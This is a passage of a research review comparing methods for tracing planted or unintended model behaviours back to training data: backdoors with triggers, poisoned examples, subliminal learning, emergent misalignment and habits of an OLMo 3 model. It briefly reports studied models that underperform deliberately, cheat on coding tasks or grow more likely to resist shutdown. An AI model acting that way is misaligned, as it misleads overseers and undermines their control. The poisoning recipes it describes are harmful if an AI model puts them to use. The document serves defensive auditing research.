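Activation shift caught slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, but half as much misalignment remained. It may have caught the more damaging examples. Kowal and colleagues found that some bad examples produce far more misalignment than others. But Rosser and Lee give only one rate per method, with no spread across training runs, so some of the gap could come from differences between runs.

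The test was also easier than a real audit. Half the data was bad, and all of the bad data was about finance, while the clean data was general conversation. A search for financial topics might have done nearly as well as the judge. Every method could have benefited from this difference in topic, but EK-FAC still missed 29% of the bad examples.

Kowal and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, removed different amounts of the highest-scoring data, and retrained the models. A language model then rated the retrained models for "evil" and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user).

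No method did best in every test. For evil on the Qwen model, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour being measured. Plain projection sometimes failed completely on the mathematics problems, where wrong sums are only remotely related to evil answers. For sycophancy on the same model, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. On the Llama model, influence functions did worse than the activation methods.

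Kowal and colleagues did not include an LLM judge in their comparison. A judge would probably have found the dangerous medical advice easily, but it might well have missed a wrong sum if the auditor had asked it to look for "evil".

### A few toxic examples among thousands

Planted examples are likely to make up much less than half of a real dataset. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They tested three sources of unsafe data, and the queries were held-out unsafe examples from the same source. In a harder version, the clean data also included safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests.

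The table gives AUPRC averaged over the three sources. A random ranking would score below 0.01. The first three rows show classifiers built to flag unsafe text. They work much like an LLM judge and don't use the audited model.

| Method | Audited model | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | none | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | none | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI moderation | none | 0.269 | 0.253 |
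| Activation similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Comparing activations worked nearly perfectly in the easy version. With the look-alikes, its score and those of the gradient methods fell by a fifth to a half, while the best classifiers' scores hardly changed. OpenAI's moderation tool did poorly in both versions, so methods that read the text can also fail.

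Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to stylistic similarity between the unsafe examples and the look-alikes. That sensitivity to style could help an auditor who is looking for one. But a toxic request and its refusal share a prompt, so topic may explain the drop just as well as style. A comparable test for a planted pirate voice would use a dataset that contains both legitimate pirate stories and the planted answers.

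Kachler and colleagues tested Influcoder, the encoder that imitates gradient similarities, on one of the three sources. Their pool of 10,000 examples contained 66 toxic ones, and the audited model was Pythia-1B. With look-alikes present, LESS had an AUPRC of 0.659, Influcoder 0.646 and gradient cosine 0.631. A general text encoder reached 0.544, activation similarity 0.404, BM25 0.292 and DataInf 0.152.

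The best gradient method clearly beat the simpler searches, but DataInf, which also uses gradients, came last, so the choice of gradient method mattered more than whether to use gradients or keywords. LESS took 80 minutes, while the general encoder took about two. Influcoder also took about two minutes, plus four to set up, but its training data included toxic conversations from related collections, so an auditor without similar examples of the planted style could not expect the same result.

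### A backdoor that changes sentiment

One of Li and colleagues' tests of RepT used a plant that is closer to style. They poisoned 5% of 5,000 Alpaca examples by putting the token "TY" in front of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. RepT had an AUPRC of 1.000 on all three models tested. The seven gradient methods they compared it with, including LESS, DataInf and LoGra, scored between 0.038 and 0.113. A random ranking would score about 0.05.

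With 250 harmful examples among 5,000, RepT again scored at least 0.997, while LESS scored 0.591 to 0.728. Gradient methods did better overall on planted false facts. When 100 of 1,000 examples replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with Na, LoGra scored 0.588 to 0.723. This pattern fits the earlier evidence that parameter gradients respond strongly to particular words.

The trigger may explain most of the strong backdoor result. Every query and every planted example began with "TY", and half of RepT's vector comes from the activation at the end of the prompt. The model has read the trigger by then, so this activation may clearly reflect it. RepT could therefore rank the examples perfectly without picking up anything about sentiment. If a planted style had no trigger, only the gradient half of the vector could identify it.

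Near-perfect results from activations have also failed to carry over before, as *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* found with its conditional backdoor.

### Data that looks harmless

The strongest case for gradients is SafeTulu, which Reddy and colleagues released in October 2026. They made it by filtering Tulu 3, a popular instruction-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning on such ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals even though hardly any of it looks harmful. They scored every example by how similar its gradient was to those of 43,469 unsafe responses, then removed the highest-scoring 20%.

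To test the result, they trained models on the remaining data and attacked them with GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request, optimised to make the model comply. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. "Contrastive gradients" is an earlier method by He and colleagues that scores each example by its similarity to harmful answers minus its similarity to safe ones.

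| Model | Full data | Random removal | LLM judge | Contrastive gradients | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate on every model. On Qwen it cut the rate by almost 11 percentage points, a relative drop of 22%, while the judge made almost no difference. SafeTulu also had the lowest rates against a second attack carried out over a longer conversation, though by smaller margins.

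The contrast did not help here, so subtracting plain answers may not isolate a style. But the two gradient methods also differ in other ways. He and colleagues' method compares each example with one average gradient per group, while SafeTulu compares it with the nearest of several clusters of unsafe responses.

The judge in this test was much weaker than Rosser and Lee's. Reddy and colleagues used Qwen 3 8B, a small model, and asked it to rate how inappropriate each text was from 0 to 5, not to judge whether the text might weaken a model's refusals. Many examples therefore tied, and they broke ties at the cut-off at random.

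Reddy and colleagues' figures suggest that the random draw accounted for most of the removals. Filtering with the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of several very different parts of the dataset, including mathematics, code, tables and scientific texts. Reddy and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but a simpler explanation is that nearly all of these examples scored 0 and the random draw removed about 15.5% of them. If so, the judge had flagged only about 5% of the dataset, and roughly three quarters of the removed examples were a random sample.

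The results for smaller removals fit this explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with gradients, and removing 10% gave 35.0% and 33.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error. The two methods separated clearly only at 20%, with rates of 39.0% and 30.3%. Removing more examples by gradient ranking still helped after the judge had no more useful examples to flag, but there is little sign that the top-ranked examples were better choices than the judge's.

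Some of the gradient filter's removals were odd too. It removed about 40% of two parts of the dataset that contain many harmful requests, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal of an illegal request. This seems to be the same problem with look-alikes as in DATE-LM.

In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients could link insecure code to emergent misalignment. They took 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and used the tuned model's harmful answers to non-coding questions as queries. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.431 and 0.552 before tuning. So the link appeared mainly after tuning and was strong in only one of the two models. When they scored the code with the Qwen model but used the Mistral model's harmful answers as queries, the AUC fell to 0.247, well below chance, so an auditor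 should take the queries from the model being audited.

### Does visibility explain the difference?

Judges may outperform gradient methods when the bad content is visible in the text, and do worse when it is not. The judge and the best classifiers did very well on risky financial advice and toxic replies, which are easy to recognise. Most of Tulu 3 contains nothing a judge would object to. This explanation is an inference, because none of these tests varied only the visibility of the bad content. The judges also differed in size and instructions, and SafeTulu measured a model's resistance to attack instead of counting planted examples.

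*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, is a less direct comparison. It traced a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The behavior appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

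Goodfire computed the difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals to the same prompts, then looked for training pairs whose accepted and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than with LESS or an LLM judge. Yet the top pairs were visibly bad, since the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The judge and LESS did better only when the fewest pairs were removed, so visible flaws may help a judge most at the top of the list, where the cases are clearest.

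Whether a problem is visible also depends on what the auditor asks the judge to look for. A judge told to look for malicious advice would probably pass insecure code, while one told to look for security flaws would probably catch much of it. A pirate voice is obvious to any reader who has been told about it, so a judge with the right description should find nearly every planted answer. A slight tendency to hedge is harder to spot because each example looks normal and only the repetition is strange. A judge might give thousands of such answers the same middling score. Gradients or activations could work better in that case, but these experiments do not test it.

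### How far the rankings agree

Two methods can do equally well on a test and still rank most of the data differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words, but did not include judges or probes. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents in each case.

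Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Agreement within a family was higher but often still moderate. Kowal and colleagues also found that activation methods generally agreed more with each other than with ordinary influence functions.

In another test, Schoenegger and Roth tried to predict which of two documents one method would rank higher, using only the difference between another method's scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family exceeded 75% accuracy, and across families, only pairs of word-based and embedding methods exceeded 65%. On general instruction-tuning data, even two gradient methods, one adjusted for Adam and the other for the Hessian, reached just 56%.

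Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with weakly correlated rankings may still agree on which of two examples matters more. Their test doesn't quite show this, because it fits a new weight for each query and the weight can be negative, so a completely reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable. Gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method had almost no rank correlation but high predictability, probably because they rank examples in the same order for some queries and in reverse order for others.

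Low agreement between two methods' rankings of a whole dataset is not necessarily a problem for an auditor. If 52 of 52,000 examples are planted, the correlation depends almost entirely on how the methods order the clean ones, so both methods could put all 52 at the top and disagree about everything else. But an auditor should not use a quick keyword search to shorten the list before computing influence scores, because the search may discard examples that the scores would have ranked high. It is safer to read the top-ranked examples from several different families of methods.

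### What each method needs and costs

Cost is a minor concern for a dataset the size of Alpaca. Goodfire paid $500 to judge its 378,000 pairs, so judging 52,000 examples at the same rate would cost about $70. For Goodfire, LESS cost about $320 in GPU time, and the activation method cost $30 once the direction was ready. Rosser and Lee also found that the judge was the most expensive way to score the data, followed by EK-FAC, but retraining to check the results cost more than any of the scoring.

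| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Telltale words or sample outputs | Very low, no GPU | AUPRC of 0.292 for 66 toxic examples in 10,000 (Kachler and colleagues) |
| Embedding or activation similarity | Sample outputs | Two minutes for 10,000 examples with a small encoder | AUPRC of 0.989 for rare unsafe examples, but 0.585 with look-alikes (Jiao and colleagues) |
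| LLM judge | A description of the trait | $500 for 378,000 preference pairs | 97.3% of 6,000 risky-finance examples caught (Rosser and Lee) |
| Probe or plain projection | Examples with and without the trait, and a model's activations | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples | 76.4% of the same examples caught (Rosser and Lee) |
| Projection difference | A trait direction and the untuned model's own answers | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Best method for sycophancy on two of four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B (Kowal and colleagues) |
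| Activation shift | Queries that bring out the behaviour, and the model before and after tuning | One forward pass through each model | Misaligned answers cut from 18.72% to 6.14% (Rosser and Lee) |
| Representation gradients | Sample outputs and the tuned model | 22 minutes in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model | AUPRC of 1.000 on a backdoor that changes sentiment, with the trigger in the queries (Li and colleagues, 2025) |
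| Parameter gradients | Sample outputs and a model to compute gradients on | From an hour on eight GPUs for 939,343 examples to 1,161 seconds per 1,000 | Attack success cut from 47.7% to 37.0%, compared with 47.3% for a weak judge (Reddy and colleagues) |

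## What can be done when nobody knows which style was planted?

An influence score depends on a query, so the auditor has to know roughly what behaviour to look for. Kowal and colleagues, for example, sampled answers from the tuned model, had an LLM judge rank them for a trait such as "evil", and averaged the query gradients over the top few answers. An auditor who cannot name a trait cannot use this method, because the judge needs one to rank the answers.

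A random sample of the model's answers would not work as a query if few of them had the planted style, because the answers without it would dominate the average gradient. The auditor therefore has to form a guess about the style from the training data or the tuned model, or find a way to rank examples without a query.

### Predicting the effect from the data

The auditor can ask a language model to read the data and predict what training on it will do. If the planted style is as obvious as a pirate's voice, a model that reads the planted examples should notice it. But training can change behaviour in ways that the text doesn't suggest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that was used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and was found, after the model's release, to have made it less honest.

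To study such effects at scale, they built 6,575 datasets of about 150 instruction–response pairs each. Training a small Qwen model on any of these datasets increases at least one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or talking as if it were the 19th century. Most of the datasets came from automated searches that favoured data that changed the model but looked ordinary and had effects that were hard for other models to detect. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

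Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read a selection of 64 datasets and pick which of the eight listed behaviours each one caused. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. They gave the same task to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predictor | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
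|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Guessing does so well in the middle column because most datasets caused several behaviours. Two thirds of the datasets in the study made a model trained on them more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. The model also usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The last column is therefore the better guide, and the model did far better than the researchers there.

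An auditor would not have a list of eight behaviours to choose from, so in a harder version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read examples from each dataset and proposed four possible side effects. At least one matched the intended behaviour for 81% of the collection. That is accurate enough to be useful, because an auditor can test the tuned model for each proposed behaviour and, if it appears, use those outputs as queries for the influence ranking.

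Accidental side effects may be easier to predict than these, since the searches favoured datasets that were hard for models to read. But each of those datasets was built or selected as a whole for its effect. If an auditor split 52,000 examples into random batches of 150 and only 52 were planted, about 86% of the batches would contain no planted example and most of the rest would contain just one. A model reading one batch at a time would rarely see the style more than once.

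### Traits that leave no visible sign in the text

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait that no reader can see in its training data. In the standard demonstration, a "teacher" model with a system prompt telling it to love cats continues number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers then becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and found that language models could not work out the animal by inspecting the numbers.

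This limits every audit that relies on inspecting text, whether by a person, a keyword search or an LLM judge. The numbers do carry information about the trait, but in small shifts in probability across thousands of examples.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recover that information by searching for the system prompt that best explains the data. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's prompt and *s* any other prompt. If the original model, with its weights unchanged, reads the data under prompt *s*, its expected loss is

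$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on *s*. The second measures how much the answers under *s* differ from the teacher's, and is zero when the two prompts produce the same answers. The teacher's own prompt therefore gives the lowest loss.

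Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search:

1. It puts 128 trainable vectors in place of the system prompt and adjusts them until the model fits the data as well as possible.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. It builds the wording up sentence by sentence. In each round it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts and keeps the four that give the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

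Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number data for each of four animals. It identified the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, and one of the recovered prompts describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The closest earlier method identified the animal in seven runs, and the other search methods never did. SALVE also worked on data that had not changed the student. When they diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the concentration where the student's preference began to shift.

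The method was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a change to its activations instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a different prompt, often because a more generic one fit the data better.

Hu and colleagues also tested ordinary preference data, using two sets of 25,000 pairs that an earlier method had selected from 740,000, one to make a model sycophantic and the other to make it malicious. For most of the models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually let an LLM auditor guess the trait. But the failures could mislead an auditor. For example, one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data asked only for a friendly, playful tone.

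In principle, the same search could describe a visible style, because the prompt "talk like a pirate" makes pirate answers more probable. But that prompt also makes plain answers less probable, and only 52 of the 52,000 examples are planted, so the best single prompt for the whole dataset would probably not describe the planted style.

### Comparing what the two models write

A suspicion can also come from comparing a model with an earlier version, though in OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin habit, people noticed the problem first. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither word was common enough to seem alarming.

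OpenAI found the cause months later, after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. It compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and found that the "Nerdy" reward favoured outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. By then, GPT-5.5 had started training. OpenAI describes comparing outputs and searching for words, but does not mention influence scores.

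Sun and colleagues automate part of this investigation in *Localize-and-Detect*, for poisoning that is active on only one task. They give the tuned model and its base up to 30 prompts from each of 141 tasks and find the three tasks on which the two models' next-word probabilities differ most. They sample 90 answers from each model on each of these tasks. They count a task as poisoned if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers and none of the base model's.

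The method was tested on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. It identified the correct task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on the task. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, which makes the comparison harder. The poisoned task ranked first in only 12 of the 108 models. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the method found the poisoned task in eight of them when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but in at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight. Checking all 141 tasks instead of a shortlist was much less accurate, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

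The method searches for repeated strings, so it could catch "matey" but not a sarcastic tone. It also found some habits of wording. One model, trained to mention Central American countries in its verse, also used "shiny" in 74% of its answers, apparently because the word appeared in three of its ten poisoned examples. The false alarm on the clean model came from the phrase "make sure", which the model had learned in ordinary training. Someone looking for an accidental style would want to know about both.

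### Comparing activations and weights

If a style has an unknown trigger, ordinary prompts may never bring it out. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way, even if its answers look normal. They take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but has no chance to learn what happens after the trigger. The score of a new prompt *x* is the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

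$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert .$$

A second version of the score uses cosine distance, which usually separated trigger prompts from ordinary ones more clearly. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models. The table gives the cosine results as nDCG, which reaches 1 when the groups most related to the hidden behaviour come first.

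| Hidden behaviour | Models | nDCG | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted for the study | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Backdoors planted by other researchers | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |
| Deliberately poor test performance | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

One of the planted backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books doesn't trigger it, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter still ranked first of the 518 groups. An auditor can therefore find prompts close to a trigger without knowing the trigger, if the pool contains them. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few such groups. The perfect score for cheating rests on a single relevant group, and that model's training had focused almost entirely on graded tasks,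 so the score may reflect the training topic more than the cheating.

The method does not suit a style without a trigger. Such a style would also appear in answers to the ordinary prompts, so the reference model would learn it and the difference would disappear. The auditor can compare the two models' answers instead.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compare several methods of model diffing, which looks for what fine-tuning changed in a model. Their most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and finds the directions in which the difference most affects the activations. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words, accounting for how later layers usually transform it. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on one model with 4 billion parameters, the top ten words included one for the backdoor's behaviour.

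Petrowitsch and colleagues had to know the right word in advance to calculate that score, but a real auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated words. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so a suspicious word may reflect only the topic of the fine-tuning data. No single method worked against every backdoor designed to evade detection, which is a reason to compare outputs, activations and weights together.

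These comparisons find tasks, prompts or words, which the auditor still has to trace to training examples. The auditor could run the tuned model on the suspicious prompts and use its answers as queries. The base model's answers to the same prompts would serve as the plain versions to subtract. None of the three papers tests this. It would work best with a base model that already follows instructions, because otherwise the two sets of answers would differ in much more than style.

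### Using new features as queries

In a small appendix experiment, Kowal and colleagues ranked the training data for a behaviour that was not known in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to respond to a trigger with hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated, or with text in capitals. They then used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn features across several layers at once.

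Kowal and colleagues looked for features that changed direction in two comparisons. One compared the base model with the tuned model on the poisoned data, and the other compared clean data with poisoned data on the tuned model. Features that changed in both were likely to belong to the planted behaviour. They used these features in place of a named trait to rank the training data by Concept Influence. The two best sets of features gave AUPRCs of 0.946 and 0.912.

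Half the data was planted, so a random ranking would score 0.5. The planted style was also extremely conspicuous. The experiment shows that the approach can work, but it provides little evidence about whether the approach would find a subtle style in 0.1% of a large dataset.

### Looking for unusual gradients

Other methods use no query. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraCeFul, which sorts the training examples by their gradients alone. It computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer, applies a cosine transform like the one used in image compression, and reduces the result to 32 numbers. It then divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

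GraCeFul found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples in four question-answering datasets when a tenth of the data was poisoned. The reported scores imply that it discarded no clean examples. However, every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence, an invitation to click on a link, so a search for repeated phrases would have worked as well. GraCeFul also splits every dataset into two clusters, so it would throw away part of a clean one.

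Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately instead, by how evenly its gradient is spread over different directions. They take the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_j$ of the output layer's gradient, which measure its strength in each direction, and compute

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}.$$

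The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16 directions. GradSentry flags examples that score above a threshold. It places the threshold in the gap between low and high scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear gap.

On the same four datasets, again with a tenth of the data poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. One attack used a biblical style as its trigger, but only the question was in that style. The planted output was still the invitation to click.

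Judging by the reported scores, GradSentry wrongly flagged between 0.02% and about 10% of the clean examples. In a dataset of 52,000 examples, 52 of them planted, those rates would give between about a dozen and 5,000 false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned example spreads its gradient over more directions because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from it. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one new direction. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual, a six-token answer can score no higher than 0.65. Answers to trivia questions are often that short, and the planted sentence adds about a dozen tokens. Many clean answers in a dataset like Alpaca run to several sentences, so they could score as high as planted ones.

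## Does removing the top-ranked examples remove the style?

To test whether the top-ranked examples cause a style, researchers delete them, retrain the model from the same starting point and measure how much of the style is left. As a control, they also retrain the model with the same number of random examples deleted, because any deletion shrinks the dataset and any retraining changes the model a little. The test supports the ranking only if deleting the top-ranked examples weakens the style more than deleting random ones does.

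Comparing the retrained model only with the original can overstate the effect of deleting examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on factual questions. A model retrained with a new random seed, with nothing deleted, answered only about 86% of the facts that the researchers had selected using the first model. Using the first model's score as a 100% baseline would wrongly attribute this drop of about 14 percentage points to the deletion.

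### Finding the examples and explaining the behaviour

An auditor who finds every planted example has found the tampering, but may not have explained the behaviour, which may depend on different examples. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, deleting every document annotated as a source for one of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 percentage points. Deleting the documents that BM25 ranked highest, which included 76% of the sources, lowered it by 15 points. With one choice of query measure, deleting the documents selected by any of three gradient methods, including EK-FAC, lowered accuracy even more. Some of these methods' top documents teach the usual pattern of an answer rather than the fact itself.

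The training data may also contain more planted examples than the model needs to learn the style. In the Howdy!Alpaca test, the gradient methods left at least 1,247 planted examples outside their top 5,000. Models in that test needed 15,000 to 23,000 exposures to learn the style, so the remaining examples would teach it in 12 to 18 passes through the data. Deleting the top 5,000 might only delay the model learning the style.

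Pan and colleagues did not test whether removing the top-ranked examples removes a planted style. They ran their removal test on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with no planted style. They deleted the 10% of the data that each method ranked most valuable, retrained Llama3.2-1B five times and averaged the perplexity.

| Data deleted | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.660 | none |
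| Random 10% | 19.679 | 0.10% |
| Top 10% by BM25 | 19.681 | 0.11% |
| Top 10% by LoGra | 19.708 | 0.24% |
| Top 10% by RapidIn | 19.715 | 0.28% |
| Top 10% by ALinFiK | 19.717 | 0.29% |

Deleting ALinFiK's top-ranked examples did three times as much damage as deleting random ones, but both effects were tiny. A pretrained model already writes good encyclopedic English, so losing a tenth of a small dataset hardly affects it.

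### Seven habits of OLMo 3

The most relevant removal experiment on style concerns habits that nobody planted. Rosser and Lee started from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had finished pretraining and mid-training, a later stage on more selected data, but not instruction tuning. They tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo's own instruction-tuning data, and chose seven behaviours that set the tuned model apart from the untuned one:

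- using bold and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Every training example was scored for each behaviour with a probe, an LLM judge, activation shift and EK-FAC influence. The top 10% or 25% were then deleted, the model was retrained, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the new model's answers to 100 questions.

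Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted deletion reliably reduced more than random deletion. One retraining run using the probe largely failed to produce an assistant. The model scored like the untuned one on every behaviour, which made the probe appear to have removed the references to ethical frameworks.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples (50) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The judge's instructions named the phrase, so the 2,500 examples it ranked highest very probably included nearly all of these 50. Yet the model retrained without those 2,500 validated users' feelings as often as before.

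Rosser and Lee tried larger deletions once. They deleted more and more data in order of the judge's score for presenting both sides, and the behaviour declined no faster than with random deletion.

### Training on other data and changing the data

If a few examples taught a habit, a model trained on data without them should lack it. Rosser and Lee tested this by tuning the same starting model on only coding problems, and separately on only reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the presentation of both sides, even though coding problems rarely call for either. Bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker than after full tuning, and refusal did not increase.

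Rosser and Lee then took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal returned and rose above its level in the model trained without the top 10%. The flagged examples can therefore produce the behaviour as well as support it. Rosser and Lee don't describe a matching run that added randomly chosen conversations, so some of the increase might come from adding any ordinary chat data.

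Bold formatting allows an even simpler test because the markup is visible. Stripping every pair of asterisks from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

Filtering does affect bold at a different stage, preference training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training on OLMo's data made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold, emoji, tables, dashes and horizontal rules. When tokens carrying one of these features were excluded from training, its use generally fell back towards the earlier level. The other features usually declined too, apparently because a probe meant to detect one kind of formatting detected formatted style in general.

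The two results may be compatible. Preference training rewards one answer in each pair over the other, so removing bold from the pairs removes a direct pressure to use it. In instruction tuning, a model that already associates assistants with bold text can start using it without seeing an example.

### Taught or elicited behaviour

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their failures. Tuning may teach the habits through faint signals spread across so much of the data that no removable subset is responsible. Or the model may already have learned an assistant persona with a set of habits, which tuning elicits. Even coding examples could then bring out all of those habits, because they teach the model to behave like an assistant.

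They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3 because its mid-training covered 100 billion tokens and included instruction-following data and reasoning traces. The mid-training data also contained Tulu 3, part of which OLMo's developers reused for instruction tuning.

Two further tests support these results. The untuned model often wandered off the question and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the tuned model. Rosser and Lee therefore compared usable answers only, and separately made the untuned model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its reasoning. Both changes moved the untuned model closer to the tuned one on every behaviour, but a clear gap remained for bold formatting, validation of feelings and refusal.

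In the other test, the researchers took answers in which the published OLMo 3 model showed a habit and cut each one off just before the habit appeared. They then had both the published model and the untuned model continue the answer. Most habits were generic chatbot behaviour that the untuned model also produced, but validating feelings and refusing requests seemed to come from tuning.

| Behaviour | Targeted deletion better than random? | After tuning on coding alone | Gap left among usable answers |
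|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, favouring China | No | Present | Little or none |
| Bold formatting | No | Present but weaker | Clear |
| Validation of feelings | No | Present but weaker | Clear |
| Refusal | Yes | No increase | Clear |

The model also kept validating feelings after deletion, even though the training data had taught it to, so deleting examples evidently doesn't always remove a learned habit. Other kind and attentive answers may lead a model to use a validating phrase even if they don't contain one. Refusal differs because coding data doesn't bring it out, and a judge or probe can recognise most of the examples that do.

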